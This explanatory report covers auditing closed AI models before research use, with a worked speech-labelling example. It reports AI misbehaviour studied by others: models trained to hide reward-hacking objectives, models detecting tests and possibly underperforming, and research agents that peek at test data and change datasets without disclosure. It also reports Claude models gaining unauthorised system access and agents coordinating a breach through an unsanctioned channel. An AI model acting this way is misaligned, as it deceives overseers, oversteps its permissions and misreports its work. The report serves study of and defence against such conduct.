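A flaw is harder to find if someone has trained the model to conceal it. Marks and colleagues studied this with an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score from the process that rates the model's answers instead of doing the task properly. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and people cannot play the same game again once they know the answer.

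AI agents can play the game any number of times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that solved it in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling findings from many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. It relied heavily on tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data, which customers of a closed model do not have. Anthropic also developed the agent on this game, so its success rates may be lower for other hidden objectives.

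A clean report from such an auditor is weak evidence. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden objective, and the auditor never reports one where none exists. If the auditor finds existing hidden objectives 13% of the time, one clean report lowers the probability only to about 18%. With a success rate of 42%, it would fall to about 13%.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, all made from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. An investigating agent questioned each model and could then name ten possible behaviours. Its list included the right one in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote many different openings for the target to continue. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all tools, the success rate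 was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group future commercial models will resemble.

The agent reliably found behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery, but often missed those that appear only under certain conditions. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. When a tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Training had left clues to the behaviour in this model, unlike Srivastava's worst-case trigger, which leaves none.

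All these behaviours were planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviour produced by such narrow training may be easier to detect than behaviour that develops more diffusely. For the speech team, the closest equivalent would be a model with a hidden preference for one party. If that preference affected the labels often enough to distort the comparison, the readers' sample would show different error rates for the two parties, so the team does not need to identify the preference itself.

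### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it has detected a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether 746 transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored an AUC between 0.76 and 0.89, well above chance, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The judgements depended partly on style, since all the models rated real conversations as more genuine when Claude had written the answers.

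This measures how well models can recognize tests when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on how often models do so unprompted. They leave open whether models act on that recognition. If they do, results could be wrong in either direction, because a model might behave better than usual, deliberately perform worse, or exploit the fact that the task is artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

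A model's outputs may not reveal that it is concealing knowledge. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, trained classifiers to tell from a model's writing on unrelated subjects whether it was concealing knowledge of some topic. When models were instructed to conceal the knowledge, rather than further trained to do so, the classifiers had some success with small models but did no better than guessing with models of 70 billion parameters or more.

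To keep audited requests from differing from the rest, the speech team sends each speech to the model separately, with the same prompt and format. It selects the speeches for the readers only after the model has labelled them all. The model may well infer that it is taking part in research, but it would do so for all 100,000 speeches.

An agent that runs a whole study is harder to test fairly. A practice dataset with a planted error may look artificial, and the agent may then check its work more carefully than it would with real data. A more realistic test would use one of the team's own past projects, with a result that the team knows but has not published.

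### Providers that alter their answers

The company itself can also cheat in an audit. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists several ways to game outside fairness tests, including giving plausible explanations for unfair decisions, supplying biased data samples, and answering auditors differently from ordinary users. Researchers call some of these practices fairwashing because they make a biased system look fair.

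Companies sometimes respond to an inspection by improving what the inspector sees instead of fixing the underlying problem. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators' search results then looked much cleaner than Meta's advertising as a whole. This case involves a search tool, not a language model, but it shows how easily a company can tailor results when it can see the auditor's questions.

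Few changes may be enough. Suppose a regulator tests the speech model on 500 speeches from each party, chosen to be equally harsh, and allows a gap of 2 points between the shares labelled hostile. If the model's real gap is 8 points, Godinot and colleagues' formula gives the minimum number of answers the provider has to change as

(0.08 − 0.02) × 500 = 30,

out of 1,000. The regulator could include some speeches whose usual labels it already knew from an ordinary account. If the provider could not tell which ones they were, 20 such speeches would have about a 46% chance of exposing the changes, and 100 would have about a 95% chance. This assumes that labels never change by themselves, which is not quite true of commercial models.

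Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit set in a much larger one. The provider has to label the whole set, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve the answers it needs without revealing which ones they are. The provider would have to falsify many more answers to hide the same gap, which makes the falsification easier to detect.

The speech team gets most of this protection without any cryptography, because it has the model label all 100,000 speeches and then draws its sample in private. To pass the check, a provider would have to make the model's labels agree with the readers' throughout the collection, and the study uses those same labels. The provider also has little reason to single out a team that studies parliament, whose audit will probably never affect the provider's reputation or sales.

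The risk is greater for researchers who study the provider itself, for instance whether its chatbot favours a political party or gives dangerous advice. The provider then has something to lose, and may know who the researchers are if they use a special research account. The researchers can send some of the same questions from ordinary accounts through the public interface and compare the answers. A difference would show that results from the research account do not describe what the public receives. It would not prove deception, since the two channels may run different software.

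## What more access adds

The speech team can check its labels against its readers' judgements, but it cannot inspect the model's internal states, search the training data or read the provider's logs. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that it is the minimum every auditor should have and that it has merits of its own, though they accept that it has blind spots. Both claims can be true, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The researchers disagree about how far auditors can trust outputs and how often they need anything more.

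### The case for each kind of access

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model. They argue that only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system people use, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently. If the speech team learned that the training data quoted mostly party B's angriest speeches, it would have reason to suspect bias, but it would still have to test the labels.

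Black-box access exposes little of a company's technology and lets an auditor try situations that have not yet arisen. The same test works on any model that takes the same kind of input, so the speech team could use its readers' labels to test several models. But an auditor cannot tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Cen and Alur mention Facebook's News Feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting.

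Casper and colleagues note that no number of clean test results can rule out every failure. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

One of their examples, auditing whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics, is close to the speech study. With black-box access, an auditor can only try examples, but white-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to tell from the model's internal states whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model treats both alike, although the classifier might simply be too weak. The speech team could run the same test for the speaker's party. A classifier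 that succeeded would prove less, because the model might encode the party without using it to choose a label.

The two papers conflict on whether test results can be trusted. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about the tests can change the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Meta's treatment of the Japanese regulators' searches suggests Casper and colleagues are right. The speech team's privately drawn sample guards against such changes.

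They also differ on how much access should be routine. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to each. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the scrutiny required. They differ partly because Cen and Alur have in mind checking many products against a known standard, while Casper and colleagues have in mind looking for unknown dangers in one powerful model. The speech team has a known standard, so its case is closer to Cen and Alur's.

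### An experiment that varied access, queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and colleagues measured how much access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had (a stand-in for the auditor's computing power). They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

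In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Each model has only one such gap, so training the probe required many models. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data with five inputs, and rewarded or penalised the gap during training so that its size varied widely across models. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries and their answers.

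The manipulation task used 1,500 similar classifiers and assumed a dishonest developer. Suppose an auditor sends one of party B's speeches, and the developer returns the answer its model gave to a different speech. The probe had to tell such answers from honest ones. To make this difficult, the substitute input was a close neighbour of the original, but the model classified it the opposite way with about the same confidence.

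The third task used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each had judged whether about 450 statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model, when told to deceive, gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

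The table gives the size of each effect. The fairness results are average errors in the estimated gap, so lower is better. The others are AUC scores, so higher is better.

| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulated answers | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.7 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest sizes |
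| Lies | The first hidden layer adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 add 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

More access adds little to measuring the fairness gap, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate those averages.

For manipulated answers, a probe given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or number of queries, because a "yes" could belong to either input. Access to the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. Even with all the layers, the average AUC was far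 from perfect.

In detecting lies, extra data could make up for only part of the missing access. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Probes with both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer reached 0.98. For Mistral, though, more data could make up for missing hidden layers. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma.

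Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together. If a company refuses to show a model's internals, an auditor may be able to negotiate for more queries instead. That trade would work well for measuring a fairness gap but poorly for detecting manipulated answers with this method.

### Why these results carry over only in part

The lie detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With all the data and full access, their average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind they had trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, a model changed its usual answer because a user had stated a harmful intention, and probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data made performance on new lies slightly worse on average when the probe could see hidden layers, and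 more access also made it worse in some cases. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. An auditor trying to catch a commercial model lying would not know in advance which kind of lie to train on.

The small classifiers are even further from the speech team's situation. They had five numerical inputs and a few dozen artificial neurons, and the probes were trained on more than a thousand classifiers whose true gaps or manipulated answers the researchers knew. Nobody has a thousand versions of a commercial language model with known biases. The largest probe had only 200,000 parameters, so the experiment also provides little evidence about what an auditor could do with a large computing budget. Goyal and colleagues note that other audit methods may do better with the same resources. One other method, comparing answers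 with those from an ordinary account, doesn't require access to hidden layers.

The explanation of the fairness result does carry over, because it depends on what the auditor is measuring and not on the size of the model. In the speech study, the equivalent of the gap that Goyal and colleagues measured would be the difference between the parties in the share of speeches that the model labels hostile. The team will know this difference exactly once the model has labelled every speech. The team's scarcest resource is its readers' labels, and Goyal and colleagues did not vary any comparable resource.

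### What documents and logs add

Internal states show how a model processes one input. Documents and logs can show what people and programs did before anyone saw a result, and this can matter more when an AI system runs a whole study.

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers. They invented a problem to make sure neither system had seen it before. The systems had to develop a method for working out which sequences of coloured shapes a hidden rule accepts. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

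Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both chose which results to report partly by looking at the test data, which researchers should save for a single final check. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate studies, ranked by their results on the training and validation data, and then reversed only the test results. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory chose the best-ranked candidate 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst-ranked one almost half the time.

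The systems also changed their data without disclosing it. In one run described in the study's preprint, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), the researchers had corrupted 30% of the test labels, so accuracy should not have gone much above 70%. Agent Laboratory reported 71%, but its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. In another run, it created its own data, and its log recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason. Neither of the papers it generated mentioned the change.

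Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for five kinds of flaw, including selective reporting and undisclosed changes to the data. Half the examples contained a flaw. When the model saw only the finished paper, it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. When it also saw the logs and code, it was right 81.5% of the time. Its F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.81, which suggests it went from catching about a third of the flaws to catching nearly four fifths.

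The test was easier than a real audit because Luo and colleagues had written detection rules for each kind of flaw and had planted some of the flaws themselves. Flaws may also be much rarer in practice. If only one study in ten had a flaw, and the auditing model's error rates stayed the same, only about a third of its alarms would be correct. A person would have to check each alarm, which the logs and code would make possible.

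Researchers can keep such logs even when the model is closed. In the preprint, The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini, and the logs still recorded what the system had done because the researchers controlled the software around the model. (They used o3-mini because Anthropic had withdrawn the system's usual model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) The speech team can likewise save every request, answer and refusal, along with the prompts it tried and rejected, but not the provider's hidden prompts or the model's full reasoning.

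Outside reviewers sometimes obtain that hidden material. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, evaluated GPT-5 before its release. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. A customer who saw only the final answers would have had less evidence on these points.

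Complete logs are useful only if someone searches the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR's outside review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

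### What outside reviewers have obtained

METR's recent reviews show how much the terms of access vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

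The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they did not think the report's evidence was nearly enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot examine these examples, so they have to rely on the reviewers' judgement.

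METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

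A company's documents are not always better evidence than outside tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about use of the model. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including results from its own evaluations.

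The investigation of the Hugging Face breach gave outsiders a different kind of access. Even narrow access like this can be valuable when investigators can publish what they find. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices under the restrictions described earlier. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's own report had left the most important questions mostly unanswered, and found the outside report far more revealing.

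Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside reviewers should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge whether the reviewers did a good job. She concedes that redactions and limited time make full openness impossible. The Hugging Face team published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra also doubts that auditors can verify most of what companies now say about the risk of losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

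Published evidence would also be more useful than a verdict to researchers with other questions. The speech team could not learn anything about its labels from a verdict that catastrophic risk is low. A record of when the provider had changed the model would help the team, even if the reviewers had collected it for another purpose.

### Why companies refuse access, and safer ways to give it

Companies mainly cite trade secrets, security and the privacy of people in their data as reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that these risks begin with ordinary API access, which people have used to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data, train competing models and bypass its safeguards. Some laws also protect secrecy. Cen and Alur cite California's privacy act, whose section on risk assessments explicitly does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets.

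These are reasons to control access, but they do not justify refusing it in every case. Casper and colleagues point out that companies already trust their employees with the same secrets, and that those employees may be more likely than auditors to pass knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They suggest three forms of protection:

- A research API could let auditors run analyses on a model's internals without copying the weights. It would need careful design, because some seemingly harmless outputs could allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights.
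- Auditors could work at the company's offices, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect nuclear sites.
- Contracts and laws could impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Casper and colleagues also describe a version of the research API in which auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests on these, and submit them for the company to run on the real ones. This would suit the speech team well, because they could write a script that searched for the 2021 codings and returned only the number of matches. The count would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the training data, but the team would still have to trust the provider to run the script on the complete data.

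Even without the weights, the team could run the ordering test for contamination and monitor the model for changes with far fewer requests if the API returned the probability of any text the team supplied. Providers may hesitate to offer this because more detailed outputs also help people who want to copy a model.

Working on site does not guarantee broad access, as the Hugging Face investigation shows. It is also expensive, and a company can host only a few visitors. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few evaluators embedded in companies, who see a lot, with many outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. A university team with one study to run will almost always be among the outside auditors.

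### Terms of service and new duties to audit

Auditors without special access have to follow the rules for ordinary customers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' terms of service, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith safety research because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. It asks companies to promise not to punish such work. Part of the problem is that a provider may be unable to tell an audit from an attack, since someone checking whether a model can reproduce its training data sends the same requests as someone trying to steal that data.

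Labelling speeches is ordinary use and should carry little legal risk. Testing for memorised text or trying to get around a filter might break the terms of use, so the team should read them first and ask the provider for written permission if they are unclear. If the provider suspended the account halfway through the labelling, it could do as much damage as a silent update.

New rules are giving some auditors more authority. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to law firm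 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These audits concern how companies manage safety, so they are unlikely to examine how well a model recognises parliamentary insults. Legal definitions can also leave out serious events. Goyal and colleagues note that California law did not require the Hugging Face breach to be reported, because it defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

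Even a legally required bias audit may not measure what a researcher needs. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur explain that the auditor must at least compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, normally using past data. A tool could select men and women at equal rates and still choose the wrong people from both groups. The same kind of audit of the speech model would show that it labels 22% of party A's speeches and 30% of party B's as hostile, but not whether those labels are right.

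The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to helping researchers because it gives some of them special access to data and systems. But its audit duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, so it may be of little use to a team that rents a model through an API.

Official auditors with access to a provider's deployment records could still help with one of the speech team's problems by checking whether a dated version name had always referred to the same weights and settings. They could publish the answer for every researcher who had used that version, and the provider would not have to reveal the weights. The accord and the Illinois law would be more useful to science if their auditors checked this. For now, the team can ask the provider directly, as METR did with its checklist for OpenAI, but the provider has no duty to reply and the team could not verify the answer.

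## A protocol for auditing a system before a study

A team that wants to use a closed model has to decide which tests to run, in what order, and what results would make it give up on the model. Several published procedures help with parts of this, but none of those below covers the whole process from the research question to the archive.

### What the published procedures cover

Michaelov and colleagues offer a checklist for authors and reviewers, and Dunn and colleagues make six recommendations for reproducible analyses. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of how researchers used AI. Pinacho-Davidson describes a two-stage assessment for organisations that build on hosted models.

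| Procedure | What researchers have to do | Evidence that counts | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelov and colleagues | Say whether any result depends on a model's general behaviour, and justify the choice of model if so | A link to the exact system, or a written justification | Accuracy of the outputs, data protection |
| Dunn and colleagues | Keep the model off the data path, or else archive, verify, record and repeat | Archived code and outputs, checks against known answers, repeated runs | Pass marks, data protection |
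| Binkyte and colleagues | Package the model's details, prompts, outputs and human edits | Logs and codes that reveal altered files | Accuracy of the outputs, pass marks |
| Pinacho-Davidson | Provoke harmful behaviour in the model, then judge the risk in the actual application | Results of automated attacks, tests in context, signed reports | Measurement error, pass marks |

In the checklist by Michaelov and colleagues, researchers first state whether any main result depends on how a model behaves in general. They can answer no for existence proofs and for solutions they checked by other means. Otherwise, they have to say whether the system is clearly identified, stable and available to others, and whether they know enough about it to support the claim. A model available only through an API generally doesn't count as stable, so researchers need a strong justification for using one.

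The speech team could reasonably answer no to the first question, because it corrects the model's labels with its readers' labels and draws conclusions only about these 100,000 speeches. If the team also claimed in its abstract that the model detects hostility with 90% accuracy, the answer would become yes. The team would then have to justify using a closed model, even though nothing else in the study had changed.

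Dunn and colleagues recommend that researchers keep the model off the data path where possible, archive its output, verify the results, consider using open-weight models, record the model version, and measure how much the output varies between runs and between models. They set no threshold for acceptable variation because some analyses can tolerate a lot and others none. To verify results, they suggest combining several partial checks, such as random spot checks and a comparison with a method that uses no language model.

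Binkyte and colleagues demonstrate their record on a literature review, for which a small Llama model organised notes that people had written. A one-page card lists the model, its settings, the intended use and what the researchers checked. It also includes a hash of the log, which is a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters it. Authors can keep the log private and prove later that they have not edited it, but the hash cannot show that the log was complete in the first place.

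Pinacho-Davidson focuses on the application because outsiders cannot inspect company governance. In the first stage, scanning tools such as Garak and Promptfoo send the model hostile prompts. A harmful answer to an ordinary question counts as more severe than one that took elaborate manipulation. The second stage, which Pinacho-Davidson calls grey-box, adds knowledge of the application's users, rules and field, although the assessor may learn nothing more about the model. The speech team gains little from the first stage because nobody will chat with its model, but it has unusually complete knowledge of the users, rules and field for the second.

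Two other guides fill some of the gaps. *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow* (Frutuoso, 2025) covers data protection for clinical research, with a yes-or-no criterion for each item. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) sets out what behavioural studies that use these models should report. Sixty-eight experts rated a list of possible items, and 80 then voted on a revised version. The 14 items with more than two-thirds support became the core of the checklist, called GUIDE-LLM.

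The core includes human validation of the outputs, but the items on the risk that the model had seen the test material, the risk of bias and comparison with other models fell short of the two-thirds threshold and became optional. A team could complete every core item without looking for contamination or differential error. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that reporting checklists can also help researchers design a study, and a team that uses this one for planning should include the optional items.

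### The order of the steps

It makes sense to begin with steps that take little work and could end the audit, and to settle data protection before sending anything to a provider. The team should also fix its decision rules before it sees any results. In *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, Zhou and Yu (2026) observed a project on provincial funding guidelines in which a preregistered test failed. The project had set a stopping rule in advance that required it to halt, so its researchers withdrew the planned claim instead of reinterpreting the result.

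The sequence below is a synthesis. Its parts mostly come from published work, but nobody has tested the whole.

| Step | What the team does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and role | States the conclusion it wants to draw and the model's part in it | Michaelov and colleagues, Argyle and colleagues |
| 2. Data path | Asks whether a script, or people alone, could do the job | Script: Dunn and colleagues; people alone: synthesis |
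| 3. Open-weight candidate | Chooses at least one to test beside the closed model | Michaelov and colleagues, Dunn and colleagues |
| 4. Data and ethics | Checks legal basis, retention terms and ethics approval | Frutuoso |
| 5. Decision rules | Writes down what counts as pass, restrict and reject | Yes-or-no criteria: Frutuoso; freezing: Zhou and Yu; three outcomes: synthesis |
| 6. Record | Saves the version, prompts, settings and dates | Dunn and colleagues, Feuerriegel and colleagues |
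| 7. Tests | Checks identity, contamination, validity and rare failures | Individual tests: published; their order: synthesis |
| 8. Triggers | Lists the changes that require a new audit | Drift checks: *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*; full list: synthesis |
| 9. Archive | Stores the outputs, logs, code and rules | Dunn and colleagues, Binkyte and colleagues |

A pass lets the team use the model in the planned role, the middle outcome allows a narrower role or a narrower claim, and a rejection bars the team from using the model. Without the middle outcome, a team that has already spent money on a model would be tempted to call a poor result a pass.

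### Data protection and ethics

Frutuoso's checklist requires researchers to classify their data by sensitivity and record the legal basis for processing it. They must also have any agreement with the provider in place before using the tool, record where the provider hosts the data, and have a procedure for removing particular data later. Identifiable patient data must stay out of public tools. A study of therapy transcripts might therefore have to rule out a closed model at this step, however accurate the model is.

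Parliamentary speeches are public, but they are still personal data. They reveal their speakers' political opinions, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects as a special category. The regulation makes an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves. This exception probably covers a member's own opinions, but not what the member said about a constituent's illness. The university's data protection officer should decide whether to remove such passages.

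The provider's terms should state how long it keeps requests, in which country, and whether it trains on them. Training on them could also contaminate later tests. If the team runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the speeches stay on those machines and most of these questions no longer apply.

### The audit of the speech study

The team wants to know whether the parties' shares of hostile speeches differ by at least 5 percentage points. A script that counts phrases would miss sarcasm, so the labels must come from a model or from people. The team picks the open-weight Gemma 4 26B and a dated version of a closed model, which it reaches through the provider's own API. Suppose the university approves the provider's terms.

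With 15 minutes of reading time per speech and an assumed wage of $25 an hour, a speech costs $6.25 to read, while the closed model labels one for about $0.004. The team plans a pilot with 100 speeches from each party, followed by a final random sample of 500 from each party once the model has labelled everything. It writes down these rules before the pilot:

| Check | Pass | Restrict | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
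| Disagreements with readers per 100 pilot speeches | At most 16 in each party | 17 or more in either party: use the model only to find examples for people to read | – |
| Share of hostile pilot speeches the model finds | At least 75% | 50–74%: same restriction | Under 50% |
| Errors in 60 minority-language speeches | At most 3 | 4 or more: make no claim about these speeches | – |
| Borderline speeches sent repeatedly during the run | No change with a z of 3 or more | Any such change: make no claim about the model's general accuracy | – |

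The limit of 16 comes from the variance of the readers' own labels, which is 0.16 if about 20% of speeches are hostile. If disagreement were much above this limit, the simplest correction would be less precise than the readers' labels alone. The other limits are matters of judgement, and another team could defend different ones.

In the pilot, the closed model's labels differ from the readers' on 6 of party A's speeches and 14 of party B's, and it finds 36 of the 40 hostile ones. Gemma's labels differ on 9 and 16, and it finds 34. Both models pass, so the team chooses between them by working out how much reading each would require. The number of reader labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance of the differences between readers and model, summed over the two parties. This sum is 0.06 + 0.13 = 0.19 for the closed model and 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24 for Gemma. With Gemma,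 readers would therefore need to label about 260 more speeches, or 65 more hours of reading, to match the precision the closed model gives with 1,000.

The team had decided beforehand to prefer the open-weight model unless it required more than 40 extra hours, so it chooses the closed model. The case for this choice is weak, because a difference of five disagreements in 200 speeches could easily be chance, and Michaelov and colleagues would probably choose Gemma. The team therefore has Gemma label all 100,000 speeches too, and declares in advance that the main analysis will use the closed model's labels. It can use the final sample of reader labels to correct either set.

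Contamination needs no separate test, because the readers' labels are new and have never been online. To test stability, the team sends each pilot speech to the closed model five times, for about $4 in total, and counts how many labels change. It also picks five borderline speeches as probes and sends each one 200 times before, during and after the run. The readers then check 60 of the 400 speeches in a minority language and find 11 errors, so the team may not draw conclusions about that group. These speeches make up at most 0.8% of either party's total, so they can hardly affect the comparison.

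The system passes for comparing the parties after correction, but not for claims about individual speeches or the minority language. The team sends it all 100,000 speeches in random order. Correcting the model's labels with the final sample removes the false eight-point gap and leaves an interval of roughly −4 to +4 points. The team can report that it found no clear difference, but it can't rule out a gap of 3 points, and it had only about a 73% chance of detecting a gap of 5.

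Reading takes 50 hours for the pilot, 15 for the minority language and 250 for the final sample. These 315 hours cost about $7,900, some 18 times the $430 for the closed model's labels. Without any model, readers would have to label about 1,690 speeches, taking about 420 hours, to reach the same precision. The model therefore saves only about $2,200 after its own costs. A team with a less accurate model, or without software for the job, might do better with readers alone.

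### If the model changes or disappears

The team checks the model's announced retirement date before starting, but the provider might still withdraw the model early. If this happens after 60,000 speeches, those speeches are a random sample from both parties, because the order was random. The team can draw the readers' 1,000 speeches from them and compare the parties with almost no loss of precision. If the team needs a label for every speech, it can use Gemma's.

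*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends that researchers measure performance on a fixed audit set before and after any change of version. The speech team can resend its 200 pilot speeches for about $1, with no new reading. Other events should also trigger at least part of a new audit:

- a change to the prompt, the definition of hostility or the interface
- a clear shift in the answers to the probes, or a sudden rise in refusals
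- new material, such as speeches from another parliament
- a new use, such as ranking individual members by hostility

How much the team has to repeat depends on what changed. A new prompt requires a new pilot, and moving to another parliament requires both a new pilot and a new final sample. If the probe results shift during the run, the team can still use the final sample to correct the labels, but it has to report the shift. Pinacho-Davidson wants oversight to continue as long as a system is in use, which suits a chatbot with daily users better than a labelling job that ends within a week.

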